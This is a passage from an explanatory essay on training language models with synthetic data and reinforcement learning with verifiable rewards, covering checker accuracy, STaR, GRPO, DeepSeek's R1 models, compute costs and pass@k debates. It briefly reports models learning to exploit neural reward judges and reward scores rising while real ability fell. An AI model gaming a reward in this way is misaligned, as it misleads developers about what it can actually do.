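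None of these studies measures how the text affects models trained on it. The web resembles accumulation more than replacement, since old pages remain available and people still write new ones. People also choose which model outputs to publish, which filters them to some extent, though content farms do little filtering. Developers can use archives from before 2022, but these contain no information about later events, and by the data processing inequality no amount of generated text can supply that information.

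### How good a checker has to be

Developers who generate data deliberately can also discard some of it. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how accurate this selection must be. They trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space) of 5×5 matrices, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 1%. The model's first answer was correct 20.2% of the time. The model often generated a correct answer that it could not pick out. Among 50 candidates, at least one was correct 60.4% of the time, but the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability was correct only 19.2% of the time.

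Their theory covers questions with two possible answers. Let p be the generator's error rate, φ the chance that the checker keeps a correct answer and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. With unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the kept answers becomes perfectly accurate if p is below

p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

and perfectly wrong if p is above it. The threshold is the point at which correct and wrong answers are equally common in what the checker keeps. Suppose a generator is wrong 70% of the time, and a checker keeps 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, 270 correct and 210 wrong ones survive. The threshold is 0.75, so training succeeds. Without a checker, the threshold is 0.5 and training fails.

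Real tasks are less all-or-nothing, because wrong answers differ and some are nearly right. In the eigenvalue experiment, a new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the generator, despite having 50 times as many examples. A perfect checker nearly doubled the accuracy. The new model began to beat the generator at a p* of about 0.65, which corresponds to a checker that keeps every correct answer and about 54% of the wrong ones. Feng and colleagues describe this threshold as close to the generator's error rate, but an accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of about 0.8, so the checker could be worse than the theory requires. By these figures, the new model began to beat the generator once the share of correct answers in its training data rose from about 20% to 32%.

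The team also fine-tuned Llama-2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on an eighth of a set of 307,000 news articles with human summaries, then had it summarize all the articles. A model trained on the eighth of these summaries that best matched the human ones beat a model trained on the entire human-written set. When Llama-3 selected the summaries, the result was hardly better than choosing at random, although Llama-3 writes better summaries than Llama-2. When Llama-2 selected them, the newly trained model beat the generator. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 picked articles that were easy to learn from. This improvement still relied on new data, because the selection drew on articles the generator had not trained on. A stronger model is not automatically a better checker, so a developer has to measure how often it keeps right answers and how often it keeps wrong ones.

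The two tasks required different resources to check the output. A standard program can calculate eigenvalues, so compute supplied both the answers and the means of checking them. Selecting the best summaries required a human summary of every article, so the filter itself relied on human data. In both tasks, unfiltered output was no substitute for collecting more data.

A checker also can't restore what the generator has stopped producing. It can reject a wrong summary, but if the model no longer writes about an obscure subject, there is no text on that subject to select. Keeping the original human data addresses that problem but doesn't remove errors from the generated text. A developer who wants accurate and varied synthetic data may therefore need both a checker and the original human data.

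## Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

Since 2024, many developers have trained language models on the models' own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The program marks new attempts throughout training, and its marks determine what the model learns, whereas the checker in the previous section cleaned up a dataset before training began.

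### Keeping the correct solutions

The simplest version needs only sampling, filtering and ordinary fine-tuning. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They had thousands of questions with answers, but only about ten worked solutions, which they put in the prompt as examples. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, repeats four steps:

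1. The model writes a line of reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. A program compares the answers with the answer key and discards the wrong attempts.
3. The developers fine-tune the original model on the attempts that remain.
4. The fine-tuned model writes the next set of attempts.

The loop stalls when the model cannot solve any new problems, because a failed problem adds nothing to the training set. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this by showing the model the correct answer, asking for reasoning that leads to it, and training on that reasoning as if the model had written it without seeing the answer.

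With these hints added to the loop, GPT-J reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. That was 12.5 percentage points better than the same model fine-tuned to give answers directly, and about as good as a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. GPT-J at first got fewer than 1% of two-digit additions right. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% of sums of up to five digits right.

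When a Google DeepMind team tried the hints, many more solutions reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, which a checker that tests only the answer cannot catch. Multiple-choice tests have the same weakness even without hints. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a random guess passes one time in five.

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues at DeepMind, 2023) applied a similar loop, ReST-EM, to Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. For each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, the model wrote 32 solutions. The team kept at most ten correct ones per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate, and fine-tuned the original model on them. After three rounds, the largest model solved 41.9% of the test problems. One round with three times as many solutions gave only 40.3%, so letting the improved model write the later solutions helped.

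Singh and colleagues also trained two copies of the model on about 5,000 problems it had solved at least once, one copy with a human-written solution to each problem and the other with a generated solution to each. The copy trained on generated solutions did better. The researchers suggest that a model learns more easily from solutions close to what it would write itself.

The generated solutions did not make up for a shortage of problems. A second round of training on a set of 2,342 programming problems lowered test scores, probably because the model had overfitted to so few problems. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that each new task would need its own collection of problems and a way to score the answers.

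### One step of GRPO

STaR and ReST-EM discard wrong attempts. Reinforcement learning trains on them too, and it generates new attempts as the model changes instead of once per round. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024.

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. The checker gives the correct rollouts a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the mean reward is 0.25. A correct rollout is 0.75 above the mean and a wrong one 0.25 below it. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group, which is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The result is the rollout's advantage:

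A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Each of the two correct rollouts has an advantage of +1.73, and each of the six wrong ones has an advantage of −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct rollouts and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to these numbers. The eight advantages sum to zero, since 2 × 1.73 equals 6 × 0.58 apart from rounding.

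*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that a problem's weight in the update is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct rollouts. The table applies the paper's formulas to groups of eight rollouts.

| Correct rollouts | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Weight of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
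| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A rare success or failure therefore counts for a lot. Without the division by the standard deviation, a problem's weight would be p(1 − p), and a problem with one success in eight attempts would count 44% as much as one with four, rather than 66%.

A model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves, because every rollout gets the same reward, equal to the group's mean. The starting model's ability is therefore very important. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight rollouts has only an 8% chance of containing a success, and an even chance requires 69 rollouts. More compute can let the model learn from some harder problems, but it does little for a problem the model solves once in a million attempts.

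The full GRPO objective also limits how far one batch of results can move the model. Leaving out some averaging, it is

average of min(ρ_i·A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_i) − β·D

Here ρ_i is the probability of the model's output after the update divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε were 0.2, the objective would give no further reward for raising a correct output's probability by more than 20%. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

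An older algorithm, PPO, uses a second neural network to predict the eventual reward from a partial solution, much as AlphaZero's v predicts the winner from a position. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the second network is usually about as large as the model. The reward is also hard to predict when solutions are long, because the model may later contradict what it has written so far. In the paper's test on mathematics problems, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did nearly as well.

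### What the compute produces

In each training step, compute produces the rollouts and usually their scores. The problems, the reference answers and the initial model must already exist. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the best-known model trained this way, was given 32 problems per step and generated 16 rollouts for each. Over 10,400 steps, it generated about 5.3 million rollouts.

Guo and colleagues describe the problems as follows.

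| Subject | Number of problems | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Compares the final answer with a reference answer |
| Programming | 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bug fixes | Runs the code on tests |
| Science | 22,000 | Compares the chosen option with the right one |
| Logic | 15,000 | Compares an option or a number with the right one |

That makes fewer than 90,000 problems. (The team also reports 1.6 passes through the data, which would imply about 208,000, so the published figures are not quite consistent.) Programs generated some of the logic puzzles, but much of the rest came from exams, contests and websites. The team left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check.

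Some checkers are easier to pass by guessing than others. The science questions had four to eight options, so a random guess would be right between an eighth and a quarter of the time. The answer to a mathematics contest problem is far harder to guess, but even there a correct number doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound.

The largest outside input was the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. Guo and colleagues say that this text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which let the model generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

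The team found that some of the web pages in that text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and concedes that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a model from August 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, this model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version. The result shows that a model can improve through reinforcement learning without having been trained on the output of OpenAI's reasoning models, though text from earlier models may still have helped.

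### From o1 to R1-Zero

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, focused attention on long written reasoning, but OpenAI did not publish its full training method. Two months later, the Allen Institute for AI named the method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in its report on Tülu 3, a family of open models. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and R1-Zero with a detailed account of their training, and a revised version of the account appeared in *Nature* that September. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as a central technique behind both o1 and R1.

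Developers had used reinforcement learning on language models before, mostly to make chatbots helpful and inoffensive. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains that those rewards depend on people's preferences, while a program can check answers in mathematics and code.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to test how far a model could get without human-written solutions. It skipped the usual first step of fine-tuning the base model on worked examples because it suspected that imitating people would keep the model from finding better ways to reason. The prompt told the model only to think first and then answer, and to mark off the two parts. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for following the format. DeepSeek did not use a neural network as the judge because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges during long training runs.

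R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. A majority vote over many attempts raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five levels in the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the easier levels was close to its final value early in training.

The model also wrote much longer solutions. Words such as "mistake", "however" and "check" became five to seven times as common, and "wait", almost absent at first, became frequent after about step 8,000. Guo and colleagues present this as an "aha moment" in which the model learned by itself to reconsider its work. That is fair in one respect, since nobody had shown it examples of doing so during this stage. However, the developers doubled the maximum length of a rollout at step 8,200 and report that both length and accuracy jumped as a result, so some of the change in style may have come from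 the extra room.

### Putting human data back

R1-Zero was good at contest problems but awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same solution, and its reasoning was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek put back some of the data it had left out:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, which human annotators and another model had rewritten in a conversational style.
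2. It trained the result with reinforcement learning, adding a reward for keeping to one language.
3. It sampled several solutions to each of many problems and kept the correct ones. It then fine-tuned the base model on about 600,000 of these, together with 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks.
4. It ran a second stage of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

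The third step is essentially STaR on a much larger scale. When no simple rule could check an answer, another DeepSeek model compared the solution with a reference answer.

The rewritten examples in the first step lowered the model's score on AIME, a mathematics test, from R1-Zero's 77.9% to 59.0%, which the team attributes to the small size of the dataset. The later stages raised it to 79.8%. Meanwhile, the model's score on an instruction-following test rose from 46.6% to 83.3%. In this case, human data contributed little to the final mathematics score but did a lot to make the model usable.

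The fourth step also shows why the method works best with a reliable checker. DeepSeek trained a neural network to score answers for helpfulness, and in one run these scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. DeepSeek therefore used such preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 training steps.

When R1 was released, it scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, about level with o1's 79.2%. These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Gibney (2025) reports in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that the methods had begun to spread beyond mathematics and programming by the time the *Nature* paper was published.

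### Learning from another model's attempts

DeepSeek also compared a smaller model's own attempts with R1's as training data. It trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model with 32 billion parameters, for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems. It fine-tuned another copy, without reinforcement learning, on the 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1.

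| Test | Own reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on R1's data |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The copy that learned from its own attempts made more than 5 million of them, but still did worse on every test than the copy that learned from R1's solutions. This is most likely because a model can only reinforce solutions it sometimes finds, and R1 could solve problems that the smaller model almost never could. Singh and colleagues had similarly found that the small version of PaLM 2 learned more from the large version's solutions than from its own, probably because the large version had solved more of the training problems.

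The experiment does not isolate that cause. R1's data also covered more kinds of task, and its long, orderly solutions may have been easier to learn from than a grade of right or wrong. But the experiment does show that the number of generated examples is a poor guide to their value, because it matters a great deal which model wrote them.

Guo and colleagues call distillation more economical, but this leaves out the compute already spent on the teacher, as it does for other distilled models. They add that exceeding the limits of human intelligence may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

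### The difference from AlphaZero

Like AlphaZero, R1-Zero learned from its own attempts, with a simple rule to decide which had succeeded. But R1-Zero had no opponent. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the player, so winning stays difficult. A set of mathematics problems doesn't get harder as the model improves. Once the model solves a problem every time, GRPO gives that problem a weight of zero, and the developer has to find harder ones or have a model write them.

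R1-Zero had no tree search. AlphaZero's search gave the network better move probabilities to copy at every position. GRPO gives each solution a single score, and every token in the solution gets the same advantage, even tokens from mistaken steps in a solution that reached the correct answer. Over thousands of rollouts, steps that usually help should appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones, so these errors in assigning credit tend to average out. The training signal is still much less precise than the one AlphaZero's search provided at each position.

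DeepSeek tried a search in the style of AlphaGo, breaking solutions into steps and using a second network to estimate which partial solutions were promising, but could not get the model to keep improving this way. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has legal moves, and when the team limited how many the search explored, it often got stuck on mediocre solutions. The network that guided the search was also hard to train. Another attempt, which scored individual steps, was difficult because it is often unclear what counts as a step or whether a step is correct.

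Language models also need a different starting point from AlphaZero, which could begin with random moves because even a badly played game ends with a result to learn from. A language model with random parameters would write gibberish, get every problem wrong and learn nothing. Pretraining, like the human replays used for AlphaStar, brings the system close enough to success that it can learn from its own attempts.

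How much pretraining this takes is less clear. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME, and their solutions became repetitive as they got longer. The team concluded that the method needs a large base model. Yet its experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which also has 7 billion parameters, succeeded. That model specialised in mathematics, so the right pretraining data may partly make up for a lack of size.

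AlphaZero and GRPO both need to keep trying unlikely options. AlphaZero adds random noise to its search, while GRPO relies on the variety in the model's own output, which training reduces. Huang and colleagues found that standard GRPO gradually stops the model from choosing improbable but useful words, such as a "wait" or "however" that would have started a new line of reasoning. Accuracy then levelled off and later collapsed. Raising randomness indiscriminately brought the collapse sooner, because it also encouraged irrelevant words. When Huang and colleagues protected only the plausible rare words, they could train a 32-billion-parameter model for 3,000 steps without a collapse.

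As in model collapse, the model's output becomes narrower, and a checker cannot restore what is missing. But here the checker keeps the remaining solutions correct, so scores can continue to rise for some time while the range of solutions shrinks.

### How much compute goes into it

Training R1-Zero, including generating the rollouts, took 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put this training at 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain the base model. Turning R1-Zero into R1 took another 46,000 GPU-hours, including 5,000 to create the fine-tuning data. DeepSeek valued all of this at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and excluding pretraining and the experiments with smaller models.

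The 3.75% is best read as a share of chip time, and the share of arithmetic operations was probably smaller. If we assume that R1-Zero's rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens, generating them at two operations per parameter per token and learning from them at six would have taken about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, counting only the parameters in use. Pretraining needed 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the rule C = 6ND, so reinforcement learning would have taken about 0.5% as much. Chips work less efficiently when they generate text, because they can't compute each token until the one before it is finished.

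By the same count, generating the rollouts takes about a third as many operations as learning from them. In AlphaGo Zero, generating the games took several hundred times as many operations as learning from them, mainly because its tree search needed 1,600 evaluations for each move. A language model writing without tree search needs one evaluation for each token.

Developers soon used much more compute for reinforcement learning. According to Khatri and colleagues, who cite OpenAI and xAI, OpenAI increased it more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. These figures measure growth, not reinforcement learning's share of total training compute. If DeepSeek had increased R1-Zero's run tenfold on the same base model, reinforcement learning would have taken 37.5% as much chip time as pretraining, or about 27% of the two combined.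 All these disclosures date from 2025, so we can't determine the share for the leading models of late 2026 from them.

Khatri and colleagues spent 100,000 GPU-hours on a single run with an 8-billion-parameter model, about as many as DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero, and on newer chips. They trained on about 53,000 mathematics problems and excluded from each update any problem whose rollouts had all received the same mark. To use more compute, they went through the same problems again. The model wrote new solutions each time, so the number of rollouts kept growing without any new problems.

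## What reinforcement learning adds per unit of compute

The amount of compute used for reinforcement learning does not show how much the model learns from it. Researchers have tried to measure the learning by counting the information in the checker's verdicts, plotting scores against compute, or testing whether the trained model can solve anything the base model could not.

### Bits per token and bits per attempt

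In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on the Oxford AIGI website, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford estimates how much information each token of pretraining text provides. GPT-4 chooses from about 100,000 tokens, so identifying the next one takes about 16 bits if all tokens are equally likely. A model that knows how common each token is would need about 11 bits, and one that also uses the context well would need about 3. Ord takes 3 bits per token as typical for most of pretraining.

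As a check, he divides the storage in GPT-4's parameters, which he puts at 3 × 10^13 bits, by about 10^13 training tokens, and again gets 3 bits per token. The agreement surprised him, but it isn't strong evidence, because the calculation gives how much the parameters could store, not how much the model learned.

In reinforcement learning, the model has to finish its attempt before it learns anything, and a pass-or-fail verdict then conveys at most one bit. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, so Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for that generation of reasoning models. Longer tasks take far more tokens. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens on each task in one of its test suites, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that about a million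 of those tokens were output.

| Training signal | Tokens per signal | Bits per token | Pretraining's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token in pretraining | 1 | about 3 | – |
| Verdict on a reasoning problem | 10,000 | at most 0.0001 | 30,000 times |
| Verdict on a long task | 1,000,000 | at most 0.000001 | 3 million times |

The last column is calculated by simple division. Counting compute instead of tokens barely changes the results, because generating a token and learning from it takes about eight operations per parameter, compared with six in pretraining.

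A verdict conveys a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability p, the verdict's entropy is

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 1%, a pass/fail verdict conveys about 0.08 bits on average, because it is nearly always the expected failure. If there is only one correct answer, seeing it conveys log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the success rate, and this grows as the problem gets harder for the model.

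| Success rate | Bits from a verdict | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10 |

So a model learns least from verdicts on the problems where it most needs help, which is one reason the small Qwen model learned more from R1's solutions than from its own attempts. A success rate of 99% also yields only 0.08 bits. Ord points out that this could hamper developers who want to make a model reliable at tasks it already does fairly well.

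Self-play largely avoids the problem. A program that plays against itself wins about half its games, so each result carries close to one bit of information. AlphaZero's search also provided a training target for every move.

### What the bits are about

R1-Zero's results are hard to explain by simply counting bits. Its 5.3 million rollouts conveyed at most 5.3 million bits about which answers were correct, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. By Ord's figure of 3 bits per token, pretraining had made about 5.5 terabytes available to the same model. Yet training on those correctness signals raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%.

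Ord anticipates some of this. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may learn much less than that in pretraining. A reward for partial success could carry more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few. Bits also differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task and the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board hardly ever does.

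That last caveat may explain most of the discrepancy. Predicting web text teaches a model about spelling, celebrities, recipes and everything else people write about. Most of this doesn't help with a mathematics problem, whereas a verdict concerns only success at the problem. A few verdicts can therefore improve one skill quickly, provided that pretraining has already brought the model close to success. They could not teach it English from scratch, because that would take far more information than they contain. This explanation is speculative and includes no estimate of how much of the information in pretraining is relevant to any given task, but it fits DeepSeek's early failures with small base models.

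Ord also expects reinforcement learning to produce deep skill in the areas developers train on, with fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared as pretraining grew. He cites as a precedent DeepMind's work on Atari games, where training on one game usually made it harder for a system to learn another.

### A curve with a ceiling

For a developer, it may be more useful to ask how far the score rises when compute does. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question, across many training runs, and fitted the following curve:

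R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the model's pass rate after training with compute C, and R₀ is its pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the pass rate follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that rises slowly at first, then steeply, then flattens.

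Suppose the model starts at 25%, B is 2, and the ceiling is the 61% that Khatri and colleagues estimated for their best method. At C_mid, the pass rate is 43%. Doubling the compute raises it to 54%, and doubling it again raises it to 59%. Any further compute can add only another 2 points.

The team measured pass rates on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection as the training problems. In the largest run, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted the pass rate up to 100,000. This is much better support than the SynthLLM projections had, but it covers only a doubling of compute, and mostly problems similar to those in training.

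Khatri and colleagues label their equation "fixed model and training data". It describes what happens when a developer keeps generating rollouts from one base model on one set of problems. Compute can then produce as much training data as the developer wants, but the score still levels off.

The ceiling also depends on details of the training setup. Calculating the final layer's outputs with higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Allowing attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Dropping problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time also raised it. When the team later undid one choice at a time in its finished method, most versions ended up near the same ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they approached it. A seems to be a property of the whole training setup, so a low ceiling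 may just mean that something in the setup is keeping the model from learning as much as it could from the problems.

How much reinforcement learning adds depends heavily on the quality of the base model. A larger Llama model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. That figure excludes the larger model's pretraining, so any saving in total compute was smaller. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size follows a power law in the compute budget.

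Training problems can be reused more times than text. *Learning from Less* (2026) cites experiments with Qwen2.5 models in which up to 25 passes over the same problems worked nearly as well as using new ones, compared with about four passes for web text. This is probably because only the questions repeat, while the model writes new answers on each pass.

### Ten thousand times the compute

Developers can also use more compute when a model answers, by letting it write more tokens first. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, November 2025) estimates how this compares with using more compute for reinforcement learning. Its main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. With 100 times as much compute for answering, o1's score on AIME rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%.

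The line for training compute is about half as steep as the line for compute at answering time, and both charts plot compute on a logarithmic axis. Matching the gain from 100 times more compute at answering time would therefore take 100², or 10,000, times more in training. OpenAI's later chart for o3 is consistent with this, as scores rose from about 26% to 88% while training compute grew 10,000-fold. Ord also finds that o3, after ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, needed only about a third as many tokens for the same score.

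His next step, comparing reinforcement learning with pretraining, is weaker. Each jump from one GPT model to the next, up to GPT-4, took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord cites two estimates that a 100-fold increase in training is worth about 1,000 times more compute at answering time, and concludes that reinforcement learning would have to grow a millionfold to match one such jump. One of the estimates comes from Jones's work on Hex. But on Jones's largest board, ten times the training replaced about fifteen times the search, so 100 times the training would replace about 225 times. By Ord's method, reinforcement learning would then have to grow about 50,000-fold, which is still enormous but a twentieth of his figure.

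Ord suggests that these poor returns fit the scarcity of information in verdicts, but scarcity alone would not produce them. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute for the same gain, its curve on a logarithmic axis would shift to the right but stay as steep. The curve flattens only if the information per unit of compute falls as training goes on. Longer rollouts have that effect. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. A given gain would then require twice as many tenfold increases in compute, but Ord's comparison with pretraining implies three times as many.

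Reinforcement learning has nevertheless improved models with little extra compute so far, because it started from almost none. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 might have raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pretraining. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI's Grok 4 launch suggests that the company reached that point in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before further scaling of reinforcement learning required large increases in total compute.

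Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It agrees that when a model can solve a task at all, letting it write more is often the more efficient use of compute. But it considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin, since Ord estimated the slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Ord had found a version of the o1 chart with relative numbers, so that complaint is only partly fair. The objection that the slope depends on the algorithm is stronger. In one of Khatri and colleagues' comparisons, their method had more than twice the slope of ordinary GRPO, although at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was such a small part of the cost.

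Epoch AI adds that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. This matters for how long users will pay for long answers, but not for how much a developer gains from one more unit of training compute. Ord's figure is best read as a rough estimate for OpenAI's methods in 2024 and 2025.

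### Whether the base model could already do it

Epoch AI also holds that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they could not have done before, however much compute they used when answering. Others dispute this, and the dispute affects who or what deserves credit. If the base model could already write a correct solution and reinforcement learning only made it more likely, then the solution came from pretraining on human text, and the compute spent on reinforcement learning only selected it.

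Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts, in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

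Suppose, for example, a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 45%. With 128 attempts at each problem, though, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

A model that gets many attempts at a math problem may reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would get about 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and for 5 of 6 in AIME. These samples are small, but the programming results also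 support the conclusion that the base model was not just guessing, since it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of tests by luck.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model could solve almost all the AIME problems that the trained model could. The base model assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this test used only two problems. Unlike the model trained with reinforcement learning, a model distilled from R1's solutions outperformed its base model at every number of attempts, which fits DeepSeek's own comparison of the two methods.

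*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports similar results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. It isolates 29 GSM8K problems that the model got wrong with its most probable answer before reinforcement learning but got right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the early improvement came from learning the required answer format, but another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which the paper describes as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

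### Evidence that training adds something

The trained models in such experiments may not have trained for long enough. One of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained for 832 steps, compared with more than 10,000 for R1-Zero. ProRL, a 2025 study that Khatri and colleagues summarise, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. Khatri and colleagues' largest run used about six times as much compute as ProRL, but they tracked average pass rates, which cannot show whether a model has gained abilities that its base model lacked.

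Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, also argue that reinforcement learning improves reasoning. A high pass@k can overstate a base model's reasoning ability, because the model may reach the right number through bad reasoning. This is most likely on hard problems, where sound solutions are rare. The checks by Yue and colleagues only partly address this problem, because they covered so few of the hard problems.

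A more fundamental criticism is that pass@k is biased against trained models. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, start from the formula for a problem that the model solves with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts, its estimated success rate p is 1/8 and its pass@256 is already indistinguishable from 1, so more training on that problem can't raise its pass@256. But training also narrows the model's output towards the solutions it already produces most often, which can lower its chance of solving other problems. So we should expect standard training to lower pass@256, whether or not the model has also learned to solve something new.

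Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the MATH problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth and last passes, its average single-attempt score on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Most of the late training went into problems the model already solved nearly every time.

They also followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of solvable problems became unsolvable. Some of these changes may be due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some problems would seem to switch between solvable and unsolvable even without training.

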